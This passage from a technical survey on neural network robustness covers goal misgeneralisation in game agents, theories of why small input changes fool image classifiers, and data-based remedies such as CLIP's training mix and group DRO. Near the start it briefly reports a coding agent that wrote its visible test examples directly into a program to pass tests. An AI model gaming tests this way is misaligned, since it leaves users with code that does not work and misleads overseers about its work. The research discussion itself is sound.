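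The reward was correct, because the agent received it only for reaching the coin. A more carefully written reward would have made no difference as long as the coin stayed at the end of every training level. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of those levels reduced the failure considerably. Exceptions also make up 5% of the cow and camel data, but a network can memorise 50 photographs. CoinRun generates so many levels that memorising the exceptions is probably harder than learning to look for the coin.

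In another game from the same study, agents earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was sensible. In tests with far more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties. The researchers also prompted a language model with sample dialogues in which the model asked for the values of unknown variables before working out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, the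 model often asked a pointless question first.

A network that relies on a wrong cue may also have learned the intended goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found that an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese had learned both to seek the cheese and to head for the top right corner, because the cheese was always near that corner in training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers found eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese's position, and could partly steer the agent by editing them.

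This evidence proves that goal misgeneralisation happens, but it comes from small game-playing agents and an older language model, so it does not show how common the problem is in the agents that companies now sell. Recent failures are also hard to classify. The coding agent in AgentSWE that wrote its two visible examples directly into a program may have learned in training to aim for passing tests, or it may have failed to write the general program. To separate these explanations, a tester needs a task that the agent can certainly do, in which passing the visible tests and meeting the requirement call for different actions. The tester should then record skill and goal separately. In CoinRun, this means counting how often the agent survives to the end of the level as well as how often it gets the coin, because a low coin count alone could mean that the agent plays badly.

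### People use shortcuts too

Animals and people take shortcuts too, so it may seem unfair to hold this against networks. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, despite their poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for smell. Similarly, a student who memorises a chapter can do better in a multiple-choice exam than one who understands the subject. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings.

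The objection is correct that neural networks are not the only learners that take shortcuts. Any learner should be expected to take them when several rules fit its training. But people are much less affected than networks when the usual surroundings are missing, and a person who learned what cows look like on farms will normally recognise one on a beach. The rats also show why the tests are needed, because the researchers did not learn what the animals could do until they removed the smell.

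The way humans recognise things is also not always the right standard. Elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant, and a network that uses it will rarely go wrong on ordinary photographs. In medicine, a network may do better than doctors because it uses a cue they overlook. Such a cue is a shortcut if it fails to predict the diagnosis at other hospitals, and comparing the network with human observers cannot show whether it does.

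## Why small input changes can flip the output

A shortcut explains why a network misses a cow on a beach, but not why its answer changes when each pixel moves by a brightness step or two and the grass, outline and coat stay the same. Researchers have proposed five main explanations for this sensitivity. The differences matter because a fault in the data needs a different remedy from a fault in the training.

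### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this sensitivity to linearity, which lets thousands of tiny input changes add up to a large change in the output. Deep networks aren't linear overall, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. The most common type of neuron is linear on either side of zero, and engineers tune older neurons, which have an S-shaped response curve, to stay mostly on the straight part of that curve.

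The best evidence that near-linear behaviour causes these flips is that a single straight step in the input fools most networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues tracked the class scores of one MNIST digit along such a step, the scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes. They also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear because it is confident only near a stored pattern. It still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a deep network. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and every deeper version that resisted the attack had a high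 error on its own training data.

Linearity can't be the whole story, since attacks that recalculate the gradient many times beat a single step, and Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The argument also leaves out half of the sum. Suppose that each of n inputs lies μ above the midpoint for one class and μ below it for the other, and that the classifier gives each the same weight w. Then

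correct evidence = n·w·μ

largest effect of the attack = n·w·ε

The total signal and the total effect of the perturbation both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, n. The attack therefore succeeds only if the perturbation to each pixel, ε, is larger than the signal in each pixel, μ, whatever the size of the image. This means linearity makes a network fragile only if its decision depends on many signals that are each weaker than the perturbation.

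### Predictive patterns that people miss

Ilyas and colleagues argued that ordinary photographs are full of such signals. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if it stays so under the worst allowed perturbation δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

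A useful feature is non-robust if a small change to the input can stop it from reliably predicting the correct label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

To test whether real images contain useful non-robust features, they trained networks on images with labels that look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule (always the next class in the list).
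3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the network answer with the target class, keeping the Euclidean length of the perturbation within 0.5.
4. Give the altered image the target class as its new label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, then test it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set contains dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful for classifying real photographs and scored about 10% on CIFAR-10.

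| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence because nearly everything a person can see in those images is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes would label real dogs as the next class and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, so the faint patterns must also occur in unaltered images and predict their labels.

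A second experiment removed the non-robust features instead. Ilyas and colleagues started with a network trained on perturbed images. For each training image, they took an unrelated image, adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original, and gave it the original's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.2% under perturbations of length up to 0.25. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 4.5% accuracy under the same attack. When the researchers repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to adjust the images, the newly trained network kept 0.8%. The training method was the same each time, so the difference in robustness came from the data.

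Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

Critics have narrowed the claim without overturning it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the perturbations also carry faint traces of robust features, which can account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in the random-target version. This objection is weaker for the next-class version, where a network that learns the robust features will mostly predict the wrong label. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are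 quirks of one network. "Invisible to people" is also a little too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes tests in which people guessed the machine's label for most adversarial images well above chance.

### The geometry of high-dimensional spaces

A third group of explanations starts from the number of inputs. In a cube with thousands of dimensions, nearly all the volume of a region that fills less than half the cube lies close to the region's boundary. Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a theorem about any classifier, however good. For a class whose region fills less than half the cube, the chance that a random image is already misclassified, or that a perturbation of Euclidean length ε can change its label, is at least

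1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the peak density of that class's images, relative to spreading them evenly over the cube. With U = 1 and ε = 2, the chance is more than 99.9999%.

Real images are far from evenly spread. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimates the volume of a box around each class as e^(−λn), where n is the number of inputs. For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. U must then be at least e^(λn), which is so large that the guaranteed chance falls below zero. The estimates are rough because each class had only 300 original photographs, supplemented with edited copies, but the theorem clearly gives no information about images like these.

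#### The space a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at the network's regions instead of the data. They define the region of a class c as every possible image that the network assigns to c with more than 90% confidence:

{x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

where D is the number of inputs, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. They call this set a perceptual manifold. To draw a sample, they start from an image of uniform random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of c, clip the pixel values to the valid range, and stop when the confidence passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples spread in with the participation ratio,

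(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ here is the variance of the samples along one of their main axes. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

For an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy, the participation ratio of the network's region was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The usual figure of about 20 dimensions for natural images comes from a different method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. That method gives at least 500 dimensions for the network's region, so the gap is very large on either measure.

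Results were similar for larger images. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528. For CLIP, it was over 135,000, and the region for a prompt of random letters was as spread out as the one for "a photo of a bedroom". But Salvatore and colleagues set the CLIP threshold at a similarity of 0.6, and natural photographs typically score about 0.3 with a simple prompt, so the CLIP region excludes most of the photographs that CLIP classifies correctly.

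They argue that a region extending in nearly every direction must pass close to every image, including pictures of other things. A toy model makes this exact. Replace the region with an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions, and put both its centre and the image at random points in the cube. Then

average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid is flat. Nothing closes the gap there, and the squared difference between two random points averages 1/6 in each direction. The second term is whatever distance remains in the other directions after subtracting the radius. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small. When d reaches 3,072, a simulation gives about 50. (The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and gives only about 11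 for the same radii.)

The theory predicts that more robust networks have less spread-out regions that lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%, and both held. The participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy had participation ratios of 80 to 140 for deer, dogs and horses, and samples from those regions looked like the animals. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

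#### Whether the spread is the cause

The correlation is striking, but it does not establish that spread-out regions cause the fragility, partly because of how the regions were sampled. The samples start as uniform noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a tiny step, the samples are still almost pure noise, so their participation ratio stays near 3,072. The sampling method therefore produces some of the correlation between the ratio and the distance.

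Strictly speaking, every such region has all 3,072 dimensions, even in robust networks. A network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so if it is 95% confident in one image, it is more than 90% confident in all sufficiently similar images, in every direction. Training can make the region thin in some directions but can't reduce its thickness to zero, and the main term of the toy formula counts the directions in which the thickness is zero.

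A third problem is that the confidence threshold is fixed at 90%. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, while robust ones are typically 60–70% confident. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant can change which images pass the threshold without changing any of its answers, so the measured region can change while robust accuracy stays the same.

The toy model also doesn't explain why such small changes can flip a real network's output. Its squared distance of 50 is a length of 7.1, but the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per input allows a length of at most 1.74. Something besides spread must bring the regions of real networks so close. One of the 18 networks had 43.21% robust accuracy with ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can gain a good deal of robustness while its regions stay very spread out.

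Training on perturbed images may well produce both the robustness and the compact regions. One test would be to train a network to shrink its regions without using worst-case perturbations, and then attack it. None of the 18 networks had been trained that way, so the claim that robustness requires compact regions is still a hypothesis, though a reasonable one.

#### Larger images and random networks

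Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested the effect of input size directly. They shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, each on one size, using several designs and defences. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the change needed fell about 6-fold from the smallest images to the largest for pictures of food, and more than 20-fold for AI-generated pictures, where the task was to identify which generator had made each one.

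So larger pictures need a fainter perturbation, although its overall length did not shrink. For the food pictures, its Euclidean length rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 as the number of inputs rose 39-fold. The number of training images stayed the same, so a shortage of data could have contributed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

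*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a convolutional network can be fragile even before training. The theorem covers two-class networks with random Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers, limited growth in layer width, and a smooth activation, which excludes the standard max(0, ·) but allows smoothed versions of it. For any input with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step flips the answer with probability at least 95%, and the step's length is bounded by a constant that does not grow with the input's size. A typical input of N numbers has a length of order √N, so the perturbation is about 1/√N of the input's length, which is essentially the smallest possible.

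The proof has three parts. The output is at most some number a in size, the gradient has at least some length C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that far against the output therefore changes it by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so the sign flips. This is the linear explanation in rigorous form, since the network is nearly linear over the distance that matters. But an untrained network has no right answers to lose, and training could in principle remove the fragility.

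### More data, more parameters or more computation

Robust networks may exist but be expensive to learn. Three theorems put the cost in different places.

#### Data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple artificial problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = y·θ + noise

where θ is an unknown list of d numbers with length √d. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of order d^(1/4) in each entry. They proved that:

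- One labelled example is enough, with high probability, for an error of at most 1% on unaltered inputs.
- About ε²√d examples are enough for an error of at most 1% when an attacker may change each entry by ε, for ε up to 1/4 and not too close to zero.
- With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning method has a robust error close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

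The third result assumes that θ is itself random. It holds for any model and any amount of computation.

The √d comes from noise in the classifier's weights. If a classifier uses one example as its weights, each weight has noise of size d^(1/4). The evidence for the right class adds up to about d, but an attacker who follows the signs of the weights gains about ε · d · d^(1/4), which exceeds d when d is large. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the attacker's gain drops below d once n exceeds about ε²√d. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55.

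The result depends on the kind of data. In a second problem, every input was +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust, but rounding each input to the nearer of the two values before classifying made one example enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which may be why robustness was easier to achieve on them. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on perturbed images classified attacked training images almost perfectly but was only 47% accurate on attacked test images, which is consistent with a shortage of data.

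Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. Robust error comes from wrong answers on unaltered inputs and from answers that change under perturbation, and only the first requires labels to detect. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, used unlabelled images to reduce the second and improved robust generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But more data can also widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between a robust model and a standard one, according to a proof cited in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020).

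#### Parameters

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), concerns the size of the network. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) lists its three assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise that the inputs cannot predict.
- The model has p adjustable numbers of limited size, and its output changes smoothly as they change.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that any function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over them: it strays from its average by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.

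If such a model fits n examples better than the noise should allow, by a margin ε in mean squared error, then up to logarithmic factors

Lipschitz constant ≥ constant × ε · √(nd/p)

The proof is a counting argument. With labels 0 and 1, a function that changes slowly is rarely near at least one of these values, with probability below about e^(−d/L²). Its chance of matching n noisy labels is therefore around e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them can match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

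A model thus needs around n·d parameters to fit n training examples of d dimensions with a small Lipschitz constant, although about n are enough just to fit them. For CIFAR-10, n·d is 154 million. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem doesn't specify the constants and the effective number of dimensions may be much lower than d. If it were 20, the requirement would be 1 million parameters, which small networks already exceed. The bound also weakens as label noise decreases, and meeting it doesn't guarantee a small Lipschitz constant.

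The limit on parameter size also matters, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that break the law of robustness. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that the law still holds for two-layer networks with unlimited weights if the activation is piecewise linear and the inputs are Gaussian or uniformly distributed on a sphere. With m neurons and n training examples, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. The paper also shows that a fit with a small Lipschitz constant exists at 2n neurons when the inputs are high-dimensional and well separated, but not that training would find it.

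#### Computation

Even with enough data and a large enough network, finding a robust classifier might take too long. In 2018 Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a problem in which a moderate number of examples contains enough information to find one. A simple linear method quickly learns an accurate but fragile classifier for this problem, but they proved that no efficient "statistical query" method can learn a robust one. Such methods use only averages over the data, known to limited precision, and most gradient-based training roughly fits this description.

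As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, the construction gives every input a faint signal that encodes its label. This signal is a non-robust feature by design, because it makes unaltered inputs easy to classify accurately but an attacker can erase it. The theorem proves that such problems exist, but there is no evidence that recognising photographs is one of them.

### What gradient descent picks

The fifth explanation is that gradient descent settles on a fragile mapping even when a robust one fits the same data and is easy to find. For example, suppose each input has 3,072 numbers and a label of +1 or −1. The first number is always 0.5 times the label, and the other 3,071 are each 4/255 times the label. A linear classifier that uses only the first number is always right, and changes of up to 8/255 can lower its score only from 0.5 to 0.47.

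Gradient descent does not find that classifier. Starting from zero, every update adds a multiple of the same pattern, so the weights stay in proportion to 0.5 for the first number and 4/255 for the others. For an example with label +1, up to a common factor,

score = 0.5² + 3,071 × (4/255)² ≈ 1.01

largest drop = (8/255) × (0.5 + 3,071 × 4/255) ≈ 1.53

The small input change makes the score negative, which flips the answer. The robust classifier and the less robust one both get every unaltered example right, so more data of this kind or a larger test set would not favour the robust one.

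Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that when training inputs are nearly at right angles, gradient training leads to two-layer networks whose output can be flipped by small input changes, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem in which any standard loss leads to an accurate but fragile classifier, and only training on worst-case perturbations produces a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one.

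For photographs, the explanation assumes that a network of practical size could be both robust and fully accurate, which nobody has proved. People manage both, at least for small perturbations, but no network has matched them. Ordinary gradient descent found a fairly robust network once Ilyas and colleagues had filtered the non-robust features out of the images, so the network that training finds depends on the data as well as the algorithm.

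### Which explanations fit together

Three of the explanations apply to the example of the 3,072 numbers. The weak inputs are predictive but non-robust features, gradient descent uses them because they reduce the loss, and their small effects add up to a wrong answer. The example is also consistent with the data theorem, because a network that has to ignore weak features gets less information from each image and so needs more images.

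Researchers disagree about how fragile networks would be if they ignored non-robust features, which help predict the label but can be altered by small perturbations. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, such a network would resist most small perturbations. Salvatore and colleagues doubt this, because robust networks compress the whole region of inputs they assign to each class rather than just dropping particular features. Shafahi's theorem makes fragility unavoidable whichever features a network uses, but only under conditions that real images do not meet.

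| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | Evidence so far | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear effects | Less linear networks are more robust | True of RBF networks, but not in general | Different neurons |
| Non-robust features | Mislabelled adversarial images teach a network to classify real ones | Confirmed, with exceptions | Filter the data or penalise use of the features |
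| Spread-out class regions | Shrinking the regions directly makes a network robust | Not tested | Train the network to be unsure about noise |
| Too little data | Robust accuracy is high on training images and low on test images | Confirmed on CIFAR-10 | More images, with or without labels |
| Too few parameters | Small networks can fit noisy labels only with a large Lipschitz constant | Proved under the stated assumptions | Larger networks |
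| Too little computation | Efficient training fails even with ample data and parameters | Proved for an artificial problem | An easier requirement |
| Gradient descent | A different loss finds a robust network with the same data and design | Confirmed in artificial problems, partly for images | Change the loss |

A developer who already trains on perturbed images can separate some of these causes by measuring robust accuracy on both the training and test sets. If it is low on both, the network is probably too small or training has not found a good solution, and more images alone will not help. If it is high on the training set but low on the test set, as Schmidt and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, more data is the first thing to try.

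## Changing the training data and how examples are weighted

A developer can keep the ordinary training procedure and change only the data or the weight given to each example. Broader data add conditions that the original set lacked, while reweighting makes rare examples count for more. Both remedies target distribution shift and shortcuts, but neither protects much against an attacker who uses the gradient to choose input changes, as CLIP's weakness to small perturbations shows.

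### Why CLIP lost less accuracy on new data

OpenAI's CLIP, which lost about half as much accuracy on ImageNetV2 as ordinary ImageNet networks, differed from them in several ways. It learned from 400 million web images instead of 1.2 million, and from captions instead of class labels. It also used a contrastive loss, which rewards a network for matching each image with its own caption rather than another's. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They compared networks by effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what the ImageNet score predicts.

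*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* tested whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness. It recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. One network was trained on the photographs and this text using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with class labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the trained text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

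CLIP training on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, gives better effective robustness than training on ImageNet. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues used the same images but almost none of the language. They first trained a network on the images alone, by matching differently altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave labels for 11% of the images, and trained the network further on those. Its effective robustness was similar to that of CLIP trained on the full captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

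The other proposed explanations also failed. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness, and rewording the prompts at test time did no better than mixing in random guesses. Earlier work had already found that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The remaining explanation was the choice of images. Captions mattered indirectly, because they let OpenAI collect varied images without paying anyone to label them consistently.

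This argument works by elimination, so it doesn't show which kind of variety helps. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the mixture directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, while keeping the dataset about the same size. CLIP models trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of the test sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Adding sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%, so variety helped but did not replace sketches of those classes.

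Some styles differed too much from the others for variety in the training data to help. A CLIP model trained on the other styles, plus quick doodles of some classes, recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes but only 1.7% from the other classes. Kempf and colleagues also found that CLIP models outperformed ordinary classifiers trained on similar mixtures, perhaps because of the detail in the captions. Captions may therefore contribute more than the 2022 experiments suggested, though less than the images.

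### Removing training images that resemble the test

CLIP's high scores could also come from having seen the test images, or very similar ones. Near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black and white sketches, appear in LAION-400M, a public web dataset for training CLIP models. The figure for ImageNet's own training set is 0.04%. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, corrected for this in three steps:

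1. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
2. Delete every web image that is more similar to the sketch than that.
3. Train CLIP from scratch on what remains.

Removing training images that closely matched the sketches took out 8.3 million of 201 million images and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to get about 14% on the sketches. Close matches therefore explain about 5 points of the 36-point advantage over that network.

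However, the procedure left many other drawings in the data. If a test sketch showed a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of chairs. A follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), found that after a similar deletion for six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and other images with simplified textures. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and kept only the images that the classifiers sorted with confidence. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images of different kinds and tested it on sets cleaned in the same way.

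| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP kept only about 40% of its accuracy on most rendition test sets. This share hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so more photographs alone would probably not close the gap.

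Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. That conclusion is fair for drawings but too strong for photographs. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and a set of photographs chosen to be hard for ImageNet networks, the CLIP model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as one trained on everything. Training on varied photographs therefore helps a network classify unusual photographs, but good accuracy on drawings mostly requires having drawings in the training data.

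Someone who wants to classify sketches need not care whether the network was trained on sketches. The distinction matters for kinds of images that are rare on the web, such as those from a new medical scanner, where CLIP's accuracy on sketches is a poor guide to how well it will do.

### Augmentation and synthetic data

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their original labels, so no one has to label new data. Common alterations to images include random cropping, mirroring, and changing the colours. Training on these copies teaches the network to ignore whatever the alterations change, so the developer must know that the alterations do not affect the correct label. A photo of a cat can be mirrored safely, but mirroring a chest X-ray swaps the left and right lungs, which can make a label that names one lung wrong.

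Training a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted with other textures made it rely on shape, but this had a major drawback. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports the network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) and ImageNet-C (photographs degraded by blur, noise and other corruptions).

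| Training pictures | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Repainted | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

Training on the original and repainted pictures together lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points but gave the best accuracy on both shifted sets. The resulting network had a much lower shape bias than one trained on repainted pictures alone. A developer should therefore keep the original pictures in the training data and judge the result by accuracy on the data that matter rather than by shape bias.

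Augmentation can also be too specific. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-50 networks further on ImageNet with a semi-transparent pattern of geometric shapes laid over half the images. The networks were then robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to patterns with new colours.

Developers can also assemble or generate whole synthetic examples. Pasting each animal onto a random background breaks the link between animal and background, although a network could learn to use the flaws that pasting leaves. A generative model can produce more natural pictures, but it may repeat patterns from its own training data. If that data nearly always showed cows on grass, its cows will tend to stand on grass unless the developer asks for something else and checks the results. Researchers training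 networks on perturbed images have also found that the quality of generated images limits how much they help.

### How much data it takes

In many tasks, error falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples n. As an illustration, suppose

error = constant × n^(−0.1)

If error is proportional to dataset size raised to the power −0.1, halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the data. A network with 20% error after 1 million examples would need about 1 billion to reach 10% and 1 trillion to reach 5%. With an exponent of −0.5, halving the error would take only four times the data. A developer should therefore estimate the exponent from a few smaller training runs before paying for a large dataset.

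Such a curve describes how error falls with more data of the same mixture. Changing the mixture can achieve the same reduction with far less data. In the 2024 CLIP experiment, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions cut the error on renditions from 82.2% to 59.2% without enlarging the dataset. On the illustrative curve, the same reduction would take more than 26 times the data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues got the best overall results with one to three photographs per rendition, according to their main text. A figure caption in the paper reverses the ratio, but an equal mix falls within both ranges.

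Zimmerli and colleagues looked for a similar curve for attacks. They tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified images that the model got wrong after an alteration, averaged over six kinds: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, object manipulations, image degradation and changes of artistic style. The best fit was

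attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

in percentage points, so ten times the data went with a rate 3.2 points lower. But larger models usually had larger training sets. When the researchers included both in one formula, ten times the data accounted for only 0.46 points and ten times the model size for 12.5. Across the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the estimated benefit of data falls from 13.5 points to 2. With only 36 models, the split between data and size is uncertain.

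DINOv2-G, which was trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many web images had rates nearly as low. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that data quality matters more than quantity. The result is suggestive, but the models also differed in design and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of image selection.

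None of the six alterations uses the network's gradient, and most are easy to see. The study therefore measures resistance to degraded, covered and restyled pictures more than to adversarial examples in the strict sense. Its curve may not hold for gradient-based attacks such as PGD.

### Giving the worst group more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group with 1% of the examples contributes little to the total unless its loss is very high. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group instead:

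minimise over the network's weights: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Groups usually combine the label with a suspected shortcut, so the cow and camel photographs would form four. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical procedure for deep networks:

1. Give every group the same importance q, with the total equal to 1.
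2. Pick a group at random, pick an example from it, and calculate the loss.
3. Multiply that group's importance by e^(η × loss), where η sets the speed, and rescale so that the total is 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's importance.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose there are two groups, η is 0.1, and the loss stays at 2.0 on the rare group and 0.1 on the common one. After 20 examples from each, the rare group's importance rises from 50% to 98%. In real training, its loss would fall in response, and the importance would stop growing. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

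One of the tests was CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the network had to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men, so the network could use gender as a shortcut. With the usual settings, group DRO did not improve accuracy on the worst group, which was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Both networks had fitted almost every training picture, so the loss was close to zero in every group and reweighting the groups had little effect.

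The remedy was to stop the network from memorising the training examples. Making the penalty on large weights 1,000 times its usual size raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, and stopping training early raised it to 88.3%. Strong regularisation was essential for accuracy on the worst group, though it hardly matters for average accuracy.

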